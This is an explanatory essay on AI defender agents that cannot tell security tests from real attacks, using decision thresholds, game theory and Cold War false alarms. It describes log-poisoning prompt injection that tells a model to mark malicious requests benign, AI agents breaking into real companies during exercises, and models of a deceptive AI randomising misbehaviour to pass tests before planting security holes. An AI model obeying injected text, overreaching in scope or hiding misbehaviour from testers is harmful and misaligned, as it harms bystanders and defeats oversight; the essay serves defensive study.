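# When autonomous agents cannot tell a test from a real attack

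## What are the ways to confuse a test with a real attack?

Banks and armies test their defences by imitating the attacks they fear. These tests have to be realistic, so the people facing them can mistake a test for a real attack or a real attack for a test. Armed forces have long had this problem, and the best-known case is the war scare of 1983. AI systems now face it too, because they guard computer networks and because developers test them by having them attack networks built only for the test.

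Suppose an AI system monitors a company's network at night. At 2:10 a.m., someone outside scans the company's servers to see which entrances respond. Twenty minutes later, someone logs in as an accounts clerk, with the right password but from an address she has never used, and starts listing the file servers. The clerk is asleep, so the password is almost certainly stolen. The login could be part of the yearly security test, which is due this quarter on a date management has kept secret. Or a criminal group may have bought the password last week and be an hour away from encrypting everything. The scan may be unrelated to the login, perhaps the work of a curious student. The AI system can end the session, suspend the account, disconnect the machine from the network, wake somebody up, or wait. Microsoft already sells security software that suspends accounts and isolates devices automatically.

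An *agent* is a system that acts as well as answers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in four allied countries, describes a language model that is connected to tools, outside data and memory and pursues a goal without continuous human intervention. A *defender agent* watches a system and can act against what it judges to be an attack. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), a research design for a defender agent, the system first applies fixed rules to the logs. If a series of logons suggests that an intruder is moving from machine to machine, the system ends the session or isolates the machine. A language model then considers whatever the rules have not dealt with.

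The scan in the scene is a *probe*, an action that explores another party's defences or reactions before doing harm or without doing any. An *attack* is an unauthorised attempt to break into a system, damage it or steal from it. A *test* is an imitation of an attack or crisis, run to learn how people or systems respond. Soldiers call their tests exercises. The *red team* plays the attacker in a test, and NIST, the US standards agency, includes authorisation in its definition of the term. AI agents can now play that role too. The *blue team* opposes them and, in NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, must defend against "real or simulated attacks". The *scope* of a test is the set of systems and methods that its organisers allow participants to touch or use. *Escalation* is a move to something more harmful or harder to undo, especially in response to another party's move, such as going from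 watching the clerk's session to ending it, or from ending it to striking back at the computer it came from.

A red team and a criminal can type the same commands in the same order. The difference is that the red team has permission, usually in a contract kept outside the network. A harmless probe differs from the start of an attack in the intent behind it. A logon record contains neither the permission nor the intent.

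### Three mistakes

| Mistake | What is true | What the party believes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A test, a harmless probe or an accident | A real attack | A bank's defender agent shuts down the payment servers because of a red team that the bank itself hired. |
| Missed attack | A real attack | A test, or something harmless | The agent takes the clerk's session for the yearly test and lets a thief copy the files. |
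| Simulation error | Real people or systems | Parts of a simulation | An agent in a hacking exercise breaks into a real company that it takes for the exercise's invented one. |

False alarms and missed attacks are mistakes by a defender, who misjudges what someone else does on the network. A simulation error is a mistake by the party that acts, in which a participant in a test reaches something outside the test and treats it as part of the exercise. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Such a break-in is a real attack on the company, whatever the intruder believes, so a single event can involve two mistakes if the company's defender also misjudges it and lets the intruder in.

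An agent can also mistake a simulation for the real world. This error doesn't need a separate name, because it harms nobody outside the simulation and most testers want agents to make it.

An agent that mistakes a test for a real attack may still respond correctly. A red team wants the defenders to respond as they would to a criminal, because it is there to measure that response. If the agent in the scene ends the clerk's session at half past two, it has done well whoever was behind the session. The false belief does harm when the response reaches further, such as when the agent takes down the payment servers on a working day or attacks a computer that turns out to belong to a bystander.

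### Why tests resemble attacks

Some tests are deliberately designed to resemble real attacks closely. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets out how financial firms should test themselves, starts with research into who would want to attack the particular firm and how. The red team then copies those attackers' methods on the firm's live systems while customers are using them. It may collect employees' passwords, prepare deceptive emails and phone calls, and send people into the building under a false identity. The framework warns that a test can also do real damage by crashing a critical system or causing data to be lost or disclosed.

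All this happens without the blue team's knowledge. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test because, according to the ECB, its purpose is to find out how well the firm detects and responds to an attack. Warning the defenders would distort the result, since they would be most alert in the week they expected the test and would look for any harmless mark they knew identified the red team. An ordinary penetration test, which looks for technical weaknesses and often examines one system in isolation, avoids much of the confusion but does not show how well the whole firm would withstand a determined intruder.

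Many large financial firms in the European Union are legally required to do this. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms that supervisors select must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, though the ECB (2025) notes that it may change the frequency for the banks it supervises. Defenders at these firms can therefore be sure that they will face a convincing intrusion approved by their own management, but they do not know when.

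If defenders go easier on whatever looks like a test, attackers have a clear incentive to make their attacks look like tests. It is much less clear how often criminals do this, but they certainly hide among things that defenders have reason to trust. Microsoft describes an intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which the attacker delivered malicious code through a legitimate program that comes with Windows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of a newer version of this tactic, in which an intruder takes over a trusted AI agent and the audit logs still look legitimate.

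People who build tests for AI agents fill the imitation networks with realistic detail, because an exercise that looks like a toy does not reveal what an agent could do to a real network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence to the agent that the target is real. Organisers sometimes don't state the scope of the test. Stating it would help, because an agent can compare an address with a list even when it cannot tell whether the address is genuine.

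### What changes when the decider is an AI agent

Human defenders face the same ambiguity, and machines do not necessarily handle it worse, but they work under different conditions, most obviously speed. In the QNET case, two detectors raised the alarm at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation as the response at 09:25:02 and had cut the device off by 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection, with no analyst involved. This is Microsoft's own account of a success, and the action was mild, since the isolation is temporary and staff can lift it. Microsoft also says the software isolates a device only when the verdict meets a 99% precision threshold. But the verdict is about whether someone has compromised the device, and a competent red team does that too. A human analyst with the same suspicion might call the head of security to ask whether it was a test, but two minutes leave little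 time for that.

How much an agent can do without human approval depends partly on a setting. Microsoft lets administrators choose whether its software deals with a threat automatically or only after approval, and recommends the automatic option. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), writing about AI agents in general, recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Both positions make sense, because waiting for approval can give an attacker more time, while acting without it can let an agent's mistake go unchecked.

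Microsoft's software follows a fixed playbook once it has reached a verdict, but agents built on language models have more freedom in how they respond. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on 40 simulated break-ins each. In every episode, an attacker progressed from a deceptive email to stolen credentials and then towards data theft, while the model could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Whenever the models acted, they identified the true threat, but they also acted against something innocent in 45% to 82.5% of episodes, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was the hastiest, taking its first such action at about the fourth of 15 steps on average. Even the model that checked most often looked at trusted evidence about its target before only 54% of its containment actions. Since every episode contained a real attack, the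 experiment measures overreaction during attacks and does not directly measure how often models mistake tests for attacks. The models are also a year old. Still, an agent that isolates the wrong machine during a real attack seems unlikely to be good at telling real attacks from tests.

Then there is the matter of copies. Two companies' security teams have different people in them, and what fools one may not fool the other. Two companies that run the same model have, in a sense, hired the same person. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) spells out the consequence: a single unusual input can make all the agents fail together, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put a number on the effect in forecasting. If N forecasters make errors with an average correlation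 of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth roughly 1.4. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, against 70.2% for one agent on its own, which given the margin of error means that the other nine added nothing.

Buying agents from different vendors does less to prevent shared mistakes than one would hope. Research reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models make similar mistakes. None of these experiments asked a model to recognise an intrusion, so it is an inference that defender agents would share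 mistakes, though a fairly safe one when the agents are copies of the same model with the same instructions.

An agent also depends more than a human analyst does on text that other people write. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and in security work the adversary writes a good part of the evidence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) explains how this works with logs. A server records the requests it receives, including fields that the sender can fill with any text. An attacker can use such a field for a line that poses as a message from the security administrator and asks the reader to mark the request as benign. When the log records the attack, it records this message too. A person would be suspicious of an administrator's order inside an intruder's web request, but a model may obey it.

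How often a message misleads a model depends on how well the message is written. In Barnes's simulations, crude orders to ignore previous instructions rarely worked, and two of the four models never followed them. Messages that fitted the situation and used professional terminology misled the models in 15% to 25% of episodes. Filtering out all text from outsiders would not solve this, because a defender that refuses to read a deceptive email cannot investigate it. In the opening scene, the agent therefore has to read a note in the clerk's session that calls the whole thing an authorised test, but must not simply believe it.

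The last difference is experience. A bank's security staff spend most of their careers with real systems and meet a full-scale test every few years, whereas an AI agent may have practised mainly on simulations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows why developers like to train this way. It is a language model that simulates an agent's surroundings, and it stood in for about 4,000 software environments. Agents trained in its controlled simulations did better than agents trained with a live search engine, and even practice in wholly invented worlds carried over to real search tasks. Because those worlds were invented, an agent could not confuse their facts with facts about the real world. But an agent that has practised mostly in simulations still has some reason to guess that the system in front of it is not real.

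Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. The company searched its training data but found no definite root cause. Barnes noticed a possibly related effect while building *OpenSec*. Models were less likely to act against the intruder when the emails and logs lacked realistic details about where they came from. The models may have taken this material for a mock-up, or they may just have had less evidence to act on.

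## How should an agent act when it cannot tell which it faces?

The agent watching the clerk's session has to choose a response, and it can choose sensibly while still quite unsure whether it is seeing a test or a theft, much as a doctor can order a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has cancer. The theory behind such choices is about sixty years old, and most of it is simple arithmetic.

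### Evidence that overlaps

Signal detection theory, which the psychologists David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, describes an observer who has to sort ambiguous signals into two classes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the theory with a commuter who looks at the sky and guesses whether it will rain. Suppose the agent gives every event on the network a suspicion score. Using the numbers from the rain example, scores average 40 for tests and 60 for attacks, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The two ranges overlap, so a score of 55 could come from either.

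The agent picks a threshold and treats anything that scores above it as an attack. With the threshold at 50, it raises a false alarm on 25% of tests and misses 25% of attacks. Lowering the threshold to 40 cuts missed attacks to 9% but raises false alarms to half of all tests. At 60, it misses half of all attacks and raises a false alarm on 9% of tests. With the same detector, fewer misses always mean more false alarms. A better detector widens the gap between the average scores of tests and attacks, but organisers of realistic tests deliberately narrow it.

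Where the threshold belongs depends on how common attacks are and what each mistake costs.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent faces an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed attack. If the agent acts, it pays F only when the event was a test, so acting costs (1 − p)F on average. If it does nothing, it pays M only when the event was an attack, which costs pM on average. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when p is above

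p* = F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also have downsides. F then stands for how much worse acting is than doing nothing during a test, and M for how much worse doing nothing is than acting during an attack. Only their ratio matters. An agent can be right to act on the less likely explanation, just as a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

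The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same calculation, Microsoft's 99% precision threshold for isolating a device would make a wrong isolation 99 times as bad as a missed attack. Microsoft probably doesn't believe that, and more likely expects human analysts to catch much of what the software leaves alone.

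Each response does a different amount of harm if used wrongly, so each has its own threshold. In an invented example, isolating a machine does 1 unit of harm if the event was a test, and failing to stop an attack does 10, so p* for isolation is 1/11, or about 9%. Striking back at the computer the session came from does 50 units of harm if the event was a test, because the agent has then attacked its own company's contractor or a bystander. With M still at 10, p* for striking back is 50/60, or about 83%.

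Suppose one suspicious episode in a hundred is an attack and the rest are tests. Suppose also that each suspicious event is three times as likely in an attack as in a test, which gives it a score of about 62 on the scale above. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99, and each independent event multiplies them by three.

| Events | Probability of attack | Average cost of doing nothing | Average cost of isolating | Average cost of striking back |
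|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.29 | 0.97 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 45.8 |
| 3 | 21.4% | 2.14 | 0.79 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 4.50 | 0.55 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 71.1% | 7.11 | 0.29 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 88.0% | 8.80 | 0.12 | 6.0 |

Isolating has a lower expected loss than doing nothing from the third event onward, even though the episode is still almost four times as likely to be a test as an attack at that event. The threshold for striking back is six events.

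Even then, the loss from striking back is fifty times the loss from isolating. The 83% threshold comes from comparing striking back with doing nothing, which is the wrong comparison once the agent can isolate the machine. If isolation has already prevented most of the damage, so that failing to strike back adds a loss of only 1, the threshold rises to 98% and the agent needs eight events. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake, in which people measure losses from different starting points. A well-known set of German loan data assigned a loss of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases.

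The results in the table depend heavily on the low starting probability, and real defenders often start with an even lower one. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per thousand harmless records, about 98% would be false.

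### Why six events may count as one

Multiplying by three for each event is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that within a test, one event does not make the next more likely. In a realistic exercise, the events are not independent. The same red team scans the servers, logs in as the clerk and then lists the file servers, because it is copying a criminal who would do all of that in order.

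Suppose that an attack always produces all six events, a third of tests are full imitations that also produce all six, and the rest produce none. Each event alone is still three times as likely in an attack as in a test, but so are all six together. After the first event, the agent knows that it faces either an attack or a full imitation, and the other five events don't help it tell which. The probability of an attack is therefore 2.9% after one event and stays there after all six. An agent that multiplied the ratios for the six events would put the probability at 88% and strike back.

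More generally, if a share s of tests imitates an attack completely, events that the imitation reproduces can never raise the odds of a real attack by more than a factor of 1/s. If one test in a hundred were that faithful, the probability could rise to about 50%, which is enough to justify isolating a machine but not striking back, however long the log grows. Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, simple programs that treat every clue as independent and so usually produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The agent needs evidence that a test would not produce, such as theft from a system that the organisers have put out of bounds.

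### One policy for both situations

If every test perfectly imitated an attack, the agent's estimate of the chance that it faces a real attack would stay at 1% however long it watched. Game theorists would put the test and the attack in one *information set*, a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines a strategy as giving each information set a single rule for choosing actions. The agent therefore cannot plan to isolate the session in attacks and hold back in tests. It has one policy for both, and should choose the one with the best average result, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. The average loss per episode is 0.99 if the agent always isolates and 0.10 if it never does, so on this evidence it should leave the session alone.

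So far this is the threshold rule again. The answer changes when what the agent does in one situation affects what happens to it in the other. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) has a neat example, in which an AI agent that manages a user's money can invest it, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation that it cannot tell from reality, and if it steals there, it never gets the money. An agent that steals with probability s each time can expect

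(1 − s)² + 3s(1 − s) = 1 + s − 2s²

which is highest at s = 1/4, where it comes to 9/8. The agent does best by tossing a weighted coin. If it could recognise the simulation, it would invest there, steal in reality and collect 3. Because it can't, the chance that it ever steals real money falls from certainty to 3/16.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a coding assistant whose goal is to plant security holes and which faces 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. If it cannot tell them apart, its best policy is to plant a hole about once in a thousand tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it plants about ten holes in real use. An assistant that can tell them apart passes every test and plants a hole in every real use.

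This is why testers want the assistant to be unable to tell tests from real use. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) found that adding tests can make this approach work as well as the tester likes. But the approach is fragile, because the assistant may sometimes be able to recognize real use, a case Kovařík and colleagues also describe. It can then behave well until it sees an unmistakable sign that nobody is testing it, so extra tests won't reveal the problem.

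### When to treat it as real

Obvious advice for an agent in doubt is to act as if the situation were real, and under some rules, AI models should assume that consequences are real. In the threshold formula, this means setting the probability that the situation is real to 1.

An agent playing the attacker in a hacking exercise should treat the target as real when it cannot tell, which means leaving it alone. Suppose breaking into the practice target earns 1 point and breaking into a real company does 1,000 points' worth of harm. The agent should then go ahead only if the chance that the target is real is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Even an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should hold back. If it turns out to be in a simulation, it has lost 1 point. The testers also learn less about what the agent can do, which gives them a good reason to state the scope clearly enough for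 the agent to get below 0.1%.

A defender that follows the same advice to "act as if it were real" will treat any apparent attack as certain, which meets every threshold it has for responding, including the one for striking back. If the true probability of a real attack is 1%, this policy has an expected loss of 49.5 per episode, compared with 0.10 for doing nothing. The advice that restrains a would-be attacker therefore leads a defender to strike back. A defender can safely assume that the people and machines its response would hit are real, but it should stay unsure whether the intruder is.

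### Asking, waiting and undoing

So far the agent has had to act or do nothing, but it may also be able to gather more information first. Medicine has a standard method for choosing among these three options. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and run a diagnostic test first if it is between the two.

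The defender agent's equivalent of the diagnostic test is a call to someone who knows the test schedule, which security staff call deconfliction. Suppose the call costs 0.2, partly because it may spoil the exercise, and always brings a true answer, but gives a real intruder time to do 2 units of damage. Isolating the machine for just the length of the call prevents that damage and costs 0.25 if the episode was a test. The cheapest choice then changes with the probability of an attack:

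- below 2.5%, do nothing
- from 2.5% to 11%, call
- from 11% to 73%, isolate the machine and call
- above 73%, isolate the machine without waiting for an answer.

In the running example, if the events are independent, the agent should call after one or two events, isolate during the call after three to five, and just isolate after six. Striking back is never the best choice. This result depends on an honest answer from someone the intruder cannot impersonate, so a note in the clerk's session is not enough.

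The reversible step is justified because it stops the damage while keeping the other choices open. An agent that isolates a machine by mistake can reconnect it, but it can't similarly undo a counterattack on a bystander. It can also escalate later if the evidence of an attack gets stronger.

Waiting can also help when nobody is available to answer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long a defender should wait after an alarm before acting. The exact solution is hard to use in practice, but in simulations a simpler, short-sighted version did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, which seem similar to the rule "isolate after three events". Waiting helps only if new evidence could change the decision. An agent that expects a test to imitate an attack fully gains nothing by waiting for a fourth event, because the test would produce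 that event too.

### Attackers learn the threshold

The biggest weakness in this calculation is the 1%. Intruders choose when and how to attack, but the calculation treats the frequency of attacks and the traces they leave as fixed. If intruders learn that the agent isolates a machine after three events, they will stop after two, and the agent will still estimate the probability of a real attack at 8.3% when the true figure is higher. Red teams also adapt to get past the defenders. Axelsson mentions old security lore that a burglar should try an alarm system during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms. A company that constantly tests its defenders may create similar conditions.

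Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the simple calculation with a game-theoretic one that lets hackers respond. Firms usually had lower costs with the game-theoretic version, because the simple one made the detector either too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two methods gave similar settings, the simple one did as well or better. It also needs only an estimate of how likely an attack is, whereas the game-theoretic version requires knowing what hackers gain and fear, which is harder to find out. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that a detector benefits a firm only if it is set to catch enough intrusions to deter hackers, and that below that level the firm is better off with no detector.

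A fixed threshold is a mistake against an opponent who adapts. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found that the defender has to vary its rule at random. Suppose that an intruder who stops after two events gains 4, one who goes on to a third gains 6, and one who is caught loses 10. If the agent isolates after the third event 20 percentage points more often than after the second, the added risk lowers the intruder's expected payoff by 2, which cancels the extra gain. Stopping early then brings no advantage, even to an intruder who knows the policy.

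Dritsoula and colleagues found that the defender should still use thresholds, but on how much the attacker stands to gain, and should randomize only among rules of this kind. Attackers respond by copying only the kinds of normal behaviour that benefit them most. An agent facing such opponents should therefore give less weight to how odd the clerk's session looks and more to what the session can reach.

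The formula for p* also still holds, because it contains no base rate. Intruders can distort the agent's estimate of p, but they cannot reduce the harm of hitting a bystander. If an agent strikes back, however, intruders can stage six suspicious events from someone else's computer to make the agent attack it.

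## What happened when Cold War forces took exercises and test data for attacks?

Officers on nuclear watch in the Cold War faced the same choice as the defender agent, but a mistake either way would have been far worse. An attack they missed could destroy their bombers on the ground, and answering a false alarm with missiles would start a nuclear war. They had minutes to decide. Like the agent, they could take a milder, reversible step, by having bomber crews start their engines without taking off.

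In the United States, satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars then tracked the missiles. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint headquarters with Canada inside a Colorado mountain, analysed the data. It sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. When something looked odd, the duty officers held a conference. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times the officers moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The causes were a falling rocket body, a Soviet training launch,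 test data and a faulty chip. The highest conference, which includes the president, had never met.

### Test data on live screens

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes the earliest well-known case, from the end of the Cuban missile crisis. On the morning of 28 October 1962, technicians at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators mistook what they saw for a real launch and reported to NORAD that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD had a few minutes at most, too little time to do much with the report. The false alarm ended when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

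On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the same computers that provided live warnings, and software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified papers, corrects that account. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

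The screens showed a simulated full-scale strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, with what Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, calls unmistakable signatures. The system also passed such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter. Officers in different places therefore saw the same attack, and could have mistaken this for independent confirmation if they forgot that all the warnings came from one computer.

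NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president, but the sensors had detected no launches. The test data ran for three minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD needed eight minutes from the start to declare that there was no attack. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the beginning they had thought the warning was very probably false.

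They also told him that NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of funds. The Air Force paid for one after the alarm. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a new test site in Colorado Springs, physically separate from the live system.

Moscow learned of the alarm from the American press, if not earlier. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting and pointed out to his superiors that false alerts were not rare. In March 1980 NORAD's commander nevertheless assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent a repetition. Nine days earlier, engineers had been running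 simulation tapes at a new radar on the west coast when the system mistook one simulated target for a real one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) dismissed this as not a valid input because the radar was not yet in service.

Later that month, the Soviets launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of a training exercise, and the computed path of one appeared to end in the United States. Of the four threat assessment conferences, this was the only one set off by an opponent's exercise. American equipment or space debris set off the other three.

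### A line test that looked like an alarm

The June 1980 alarms also began with a kind of test. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May the fault made SAC's screen show 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the officers ignored them.

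Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events of the 3 June alarm from official accounts that do not fully agree. The times below are in Washington time and follow his *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. |
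| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared. The crews shut down the engines but stay on board. |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
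| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later. |

The officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons would not have helped in November 1979, when the false data came from a test program rather than a broken chip. The program was designed to simulate an attack, and its data looked like one at every command post, so the officers could rely only on the sensors.

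The duty officer called the higher conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false, and it is hard to see why. Hart and Goldwater explain it as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. The conference came with a standard list of precautions, so the step that was supposed to end the alarm put another aircraft in the air for several hours. He argues more broadly that having a human in the loop guaranteed little. The officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but they still gave weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists had no entry for a machine they did not trust.

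Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping that the fault would reappear, and it did. SAC sent its crews to the bombers again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Hart and Goldwater defend the first alert as prudent, since the bombers had only minutes to escape and could not leave on an attack mission without many further orders. That defence is much weaker for the second alert, when everyone concerned had reason to know that the system produced false warnings.

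NORAD then changed the line test so that it no longer included a missile count. It also gave its staff their first display of what they were sending to others. SAC's duty officer, who previously had to act on any indication of attack, now had instructions to compare NORAD's display with the sensors under most conditions before acting.

The alarm may also have come within a minute of reaching the president. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back and was about to call Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates connects the incident with exercise tapes, and the Archive placed it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to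 3 June 1980. The time of the calls fits the June date well. If Kimball is right, the chip caused this alarm, not test data.

### Petrov's night and the Norwegian rocket

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Nobody was running a test when the computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that sunlight on high clouds triggered a false reading from a satellite that watched American missile fields.

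Petrov knew the warning system better than most duty officers would have. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing. It also made little sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

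BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) tells the popular version, in which Petrov decided not to report the launches and Soviet protocol called for retaliation. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he was not the only safeguard against war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three more command centres stood between Petrov's army and a decision. Specialists also disagree about what a confirmed alarm would have set off. Some think Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions on their own soil, but a CIA study that the National Security Archive (2025) published attributes to them a doctrine of launching on warning.

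The Norwegian case came after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews on duty. They saw a rocket climbing like a missile from an American submarine and raised the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended once the rocket's path showed it was not heading towards Russia. It remains unclear how seriously Yeltsin and his generals took the alarm.

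### Able Archer 83

In these cases the people on watch had to judge a machine's output within minutes, whereas in 1983 Soviet and American officers had to interpret each other's actions over weeks.

Every autumn NATO practised for a war in Europe in a series of exercises called Autumn Forge. In the last exercise of each series, Able Archer, headquarters staff rehearsed sending one another the messages that would release nuclear weapons. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the 1983 scenario, in which Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and, on 4 November, cross into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responds with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack on the heart of the Soviet bloc.

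Soviet listeners knew the exercise from earlier years, but some of it was new. According to a British summary from March 1984, reprinted by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with forces at General Alert, but in 1983 a series of messages moved them there on paper from normal readiness, one stage at a time, much as in a real mobilisation. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence during Autumn Forge. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and participants several times mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes".

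Soviet intelligence had been searching for signs of an attack for more than two years. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The project became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 Moscow sent its station chiefs a directive with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks (summarised in National Security Archive, 2018). Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing, and to report on some of this at least every two weeks. Moscow warned them that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres, a method Soviet planners knew from their own practice.

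A later list of indicators, which Miles found in the East German archives, includes full car parks at the White House, officials leaving balls abruptly, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. A few were sensible, such as activity at missile depots, but many of the others also happen in peacetime.

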